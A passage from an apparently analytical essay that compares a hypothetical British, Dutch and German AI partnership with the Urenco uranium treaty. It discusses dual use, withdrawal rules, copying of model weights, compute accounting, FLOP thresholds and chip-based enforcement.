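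But the British army could also use the model to look for flaws in its own software, which is much easier to justify as a peaceful use. If an adversary used the same software, the results would also show where to attack. As Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey point out, the same cyber skills serve both defence and attack. The disagreement over Watts Bar had a similar cause, since the plant makes both electricity and tritium.

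The drafters could try to define the limit more precisely:

- A ban on all use by armed forces and intelligence services would be easy to understand, but it would stop an army from using the model to translate a manual or repair its own software.
- A ban on entering a computer network without its owner's permission would address what Germany and the Netherlands fear, while leaving defensive work alone.

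The second rule seems better, but the partners could enforce it only if each host kept records of how it used the model and showed them to inspectors. Britain would be reluctant to show its partners the records of a secret operation, just as it would be reluctant to show inspectors the design of a naval fuel core.

If the objections became too inconvenient, Britain could leave by giving a year's notice. During that year it would remain a full member and could keep receiving improved versions of the model. After leaving, it would still have to protect the secrets and accept inspections, but Article XVII does not preserve the limits on using shared information. Britain could therefore claim more freedom to use the weights than it had as a member.

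Germany and the Netherlands would keep their copies too, so the three countries would not have to argue over who gets the plant. They could ask Britain to delete its copy, but they could not reliably check that it had not kept another. Stopping the updates as soon as a government gives notice would therefore help more. Abecassis and colleagues estimate in one place that openly available models are about three months behind the best closed ones, and in another that they are more than six months behind. If the gap stays well below a year, Britain would finish its notice period with a model weaker than the best openly available ones, unless it had kept improving its copy alone.

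The result depends heavily on who holds the AI. If the only copy were in the Netherlands, the Dutch could see how much the British used it and cut them off. If the only copy were in Britain, the objectors could do very little. Under a split that requires any two of the three hosts to run the AI, Germany and the Netherlands could block Britain by refusing together, but either could let Britain go ahead. A split that requires all three would give each government the same veto over use that Almelo gives it over exports.

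### Where the comparison with uranium fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy and is hard to detect, that private companies do much of the research, and that people disagree about the dangers. Hatz replies that comparing different technologies can still be useful because it can show which policies would fail. AI's differences from uranium suggest several changes to the Almelo rules.

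**Copying.** As AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues, people can copy technical knowledge and trained models indefinitely, while nuclear technology depends on scarce raw materials. Consider a model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes. It takes up two terabytes, and a connection that carries ten gigabits a second could transmit it in

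$$\frac{2\times10^{12}\times 8}{10^{10}} = 1{,}600 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 27 minutes. Khan spent 16 days with the German centrifuge papers, and Pakistan still needed more than two years and a long list of suppliers before it enriched any uranium. A thief with the weights of an AI model would have the finished product. The duty to report a leak "without delay" would come too late unless the partners could detect and interrupt the transfer itself.

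Stolen weights are useless without computers, but running one copy of a model takes far fewer computers than training it. The H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia and a common yardstick for computing power, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could hold the two terabytes of weights. The thief would need a few more for working space, but many companies and almost any government could get that many. Serving millions of people, or training a better model, would require a large data centre.

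**Accounting.** Inspectors at an enrichment plant can weigh the uranium that enters and leaves. Using an AI model consumes electricity and computer time, but no material that has to balance at the end of the year. Inspectors could count computing work instead. AI researchers measure this in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Forethought would require approval for any training run outside the joint project that uses more than $10^{27}$ FLOP. If an H100 does $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second, a data centre with 100,000 of them would need

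$$\frac{10^{27}}{100{,}000\times 4\times10^{14}} = 2.5\times10^{7} \text{ seconds}$$

or about 289 days. It would be hard to hide so much work from inspectors with access to the site. Belfield describes one way to check. An auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run.

Misuse of a finished model would be much harder to find. If the inspectors' accounts had an uncertainty of about 0.2%, as the IAEA expects at enrichment plants, the inspectors could miss 200 chips at this data centre, enough to run eight copies of the model in the example above. The challenges would not help much either, because they show whether a chip is busy but not what it is computing. This protects commercial secrets, but it also means an auditor could not tell whether the chips were being used for a chatbot or a British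 cyber attack.

Uranium enriched to 20% is the same everywhere, and a laboratory can measure it. The dividing lines proposed for AI are less stable. Belfield describes $10^{26}$ FLOP as an emerging standard for additional scrutiny, and Forethought's limit is ten times higher. Both expect the threshold to change. The amount of computation is also only a rough guide to danger, because developers often discover what a model can do after training it.

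AI Frontiers adds that AI's strategic value grows continuously, whereas a country either has nuclear weapons or does not. This overstates the contrast a little, because the 20% line is also a convention on a gradual scale, and governments could agree on such a line for AI. It would be harder to find a measurement that still tracks the danger a few years later. A treaty could leave the number to a technical committee, but under the unanimity rule any government that benefited from an outdated number could block a change.

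**Speed.** The dispute over Brazil's fuel took about two and a half years. Abecassis and colleagues estimate, with many reservations, that the cost of a leading training run grows by a factor of 2.4 each year. At that rate, it would increase almost ninefold during a dispute of the same length ($2.4^{2.5} \approx 8.9$), and the disputed model would be long out of date. A veto that only delays an export might therefore be more powerful for AI than under Almelo, because the customer might no longer want the model once it was available.

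Forethought allows for change by making its treaty temporary. The members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first. Almelo requires no regular review, which mattered less for centrifuges because they run for decades. An AI partnership would probably need to review its technical limits every few months, set short deadlines for its committee, and have a rule for missed deadlines.

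### Chips and large data centres

Belfield disagrees with those who consider AI too intangible to control, because training the most capable models requires enormous amounts of equipment. Each nuclear item controlled under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the production of advanced AI chips have only one to three. A partner that broke away with a copy of the weights would still need these companies in order to build a better model, much as a Urenco host needs ETC for new centrifuges.

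Chips might also make some treaty rules enforce themselves. Belfield discusses two possible features:

- With multiparty control, the chips for a large training run would start only after every partner had approved the work cryptographically.
- With remote enforcement, a chip would slow down or stop unless it kept receiving a signed permit.

Multiparty control would give each partner a veto over training, including training inside another partner's territory, where the Almelo committee has little power. Forethought's plan adds kill switches at the data centres, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to them. But the chip features still need research, and a host with its own engineers would have years to look for a way round them. The features would also do little about weights already copied to ordinary chips.

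Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would lose much of their appeal if better methods let developers train large models on scattered computers or with much less computing power. The advances in training across several countries help mid-sized states pool their computers, but they could also help one of those states train a model secretly at several small sites.

Dependence on chips would help hold a partnership together only if the partners controlled the supply. The Netherlands has some influence because the Dutch company ASML makes machines essential for producing advanced chips. But Abecassis and colleagues note that AI computing in practice relies on American chips, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey put Europe's operational AI computing capacity at roughly a tenth of America's. Renting computers abroad may also become less secure. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed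 a bill that would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to American technology, according to The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026).

The Urenco partners escaped their dependence on American fuel by building their own centrifuges. A British, Dutch and German AI project would start with chips designed in the United States, so the US government could limit the project's growth even without a seat on its committee.
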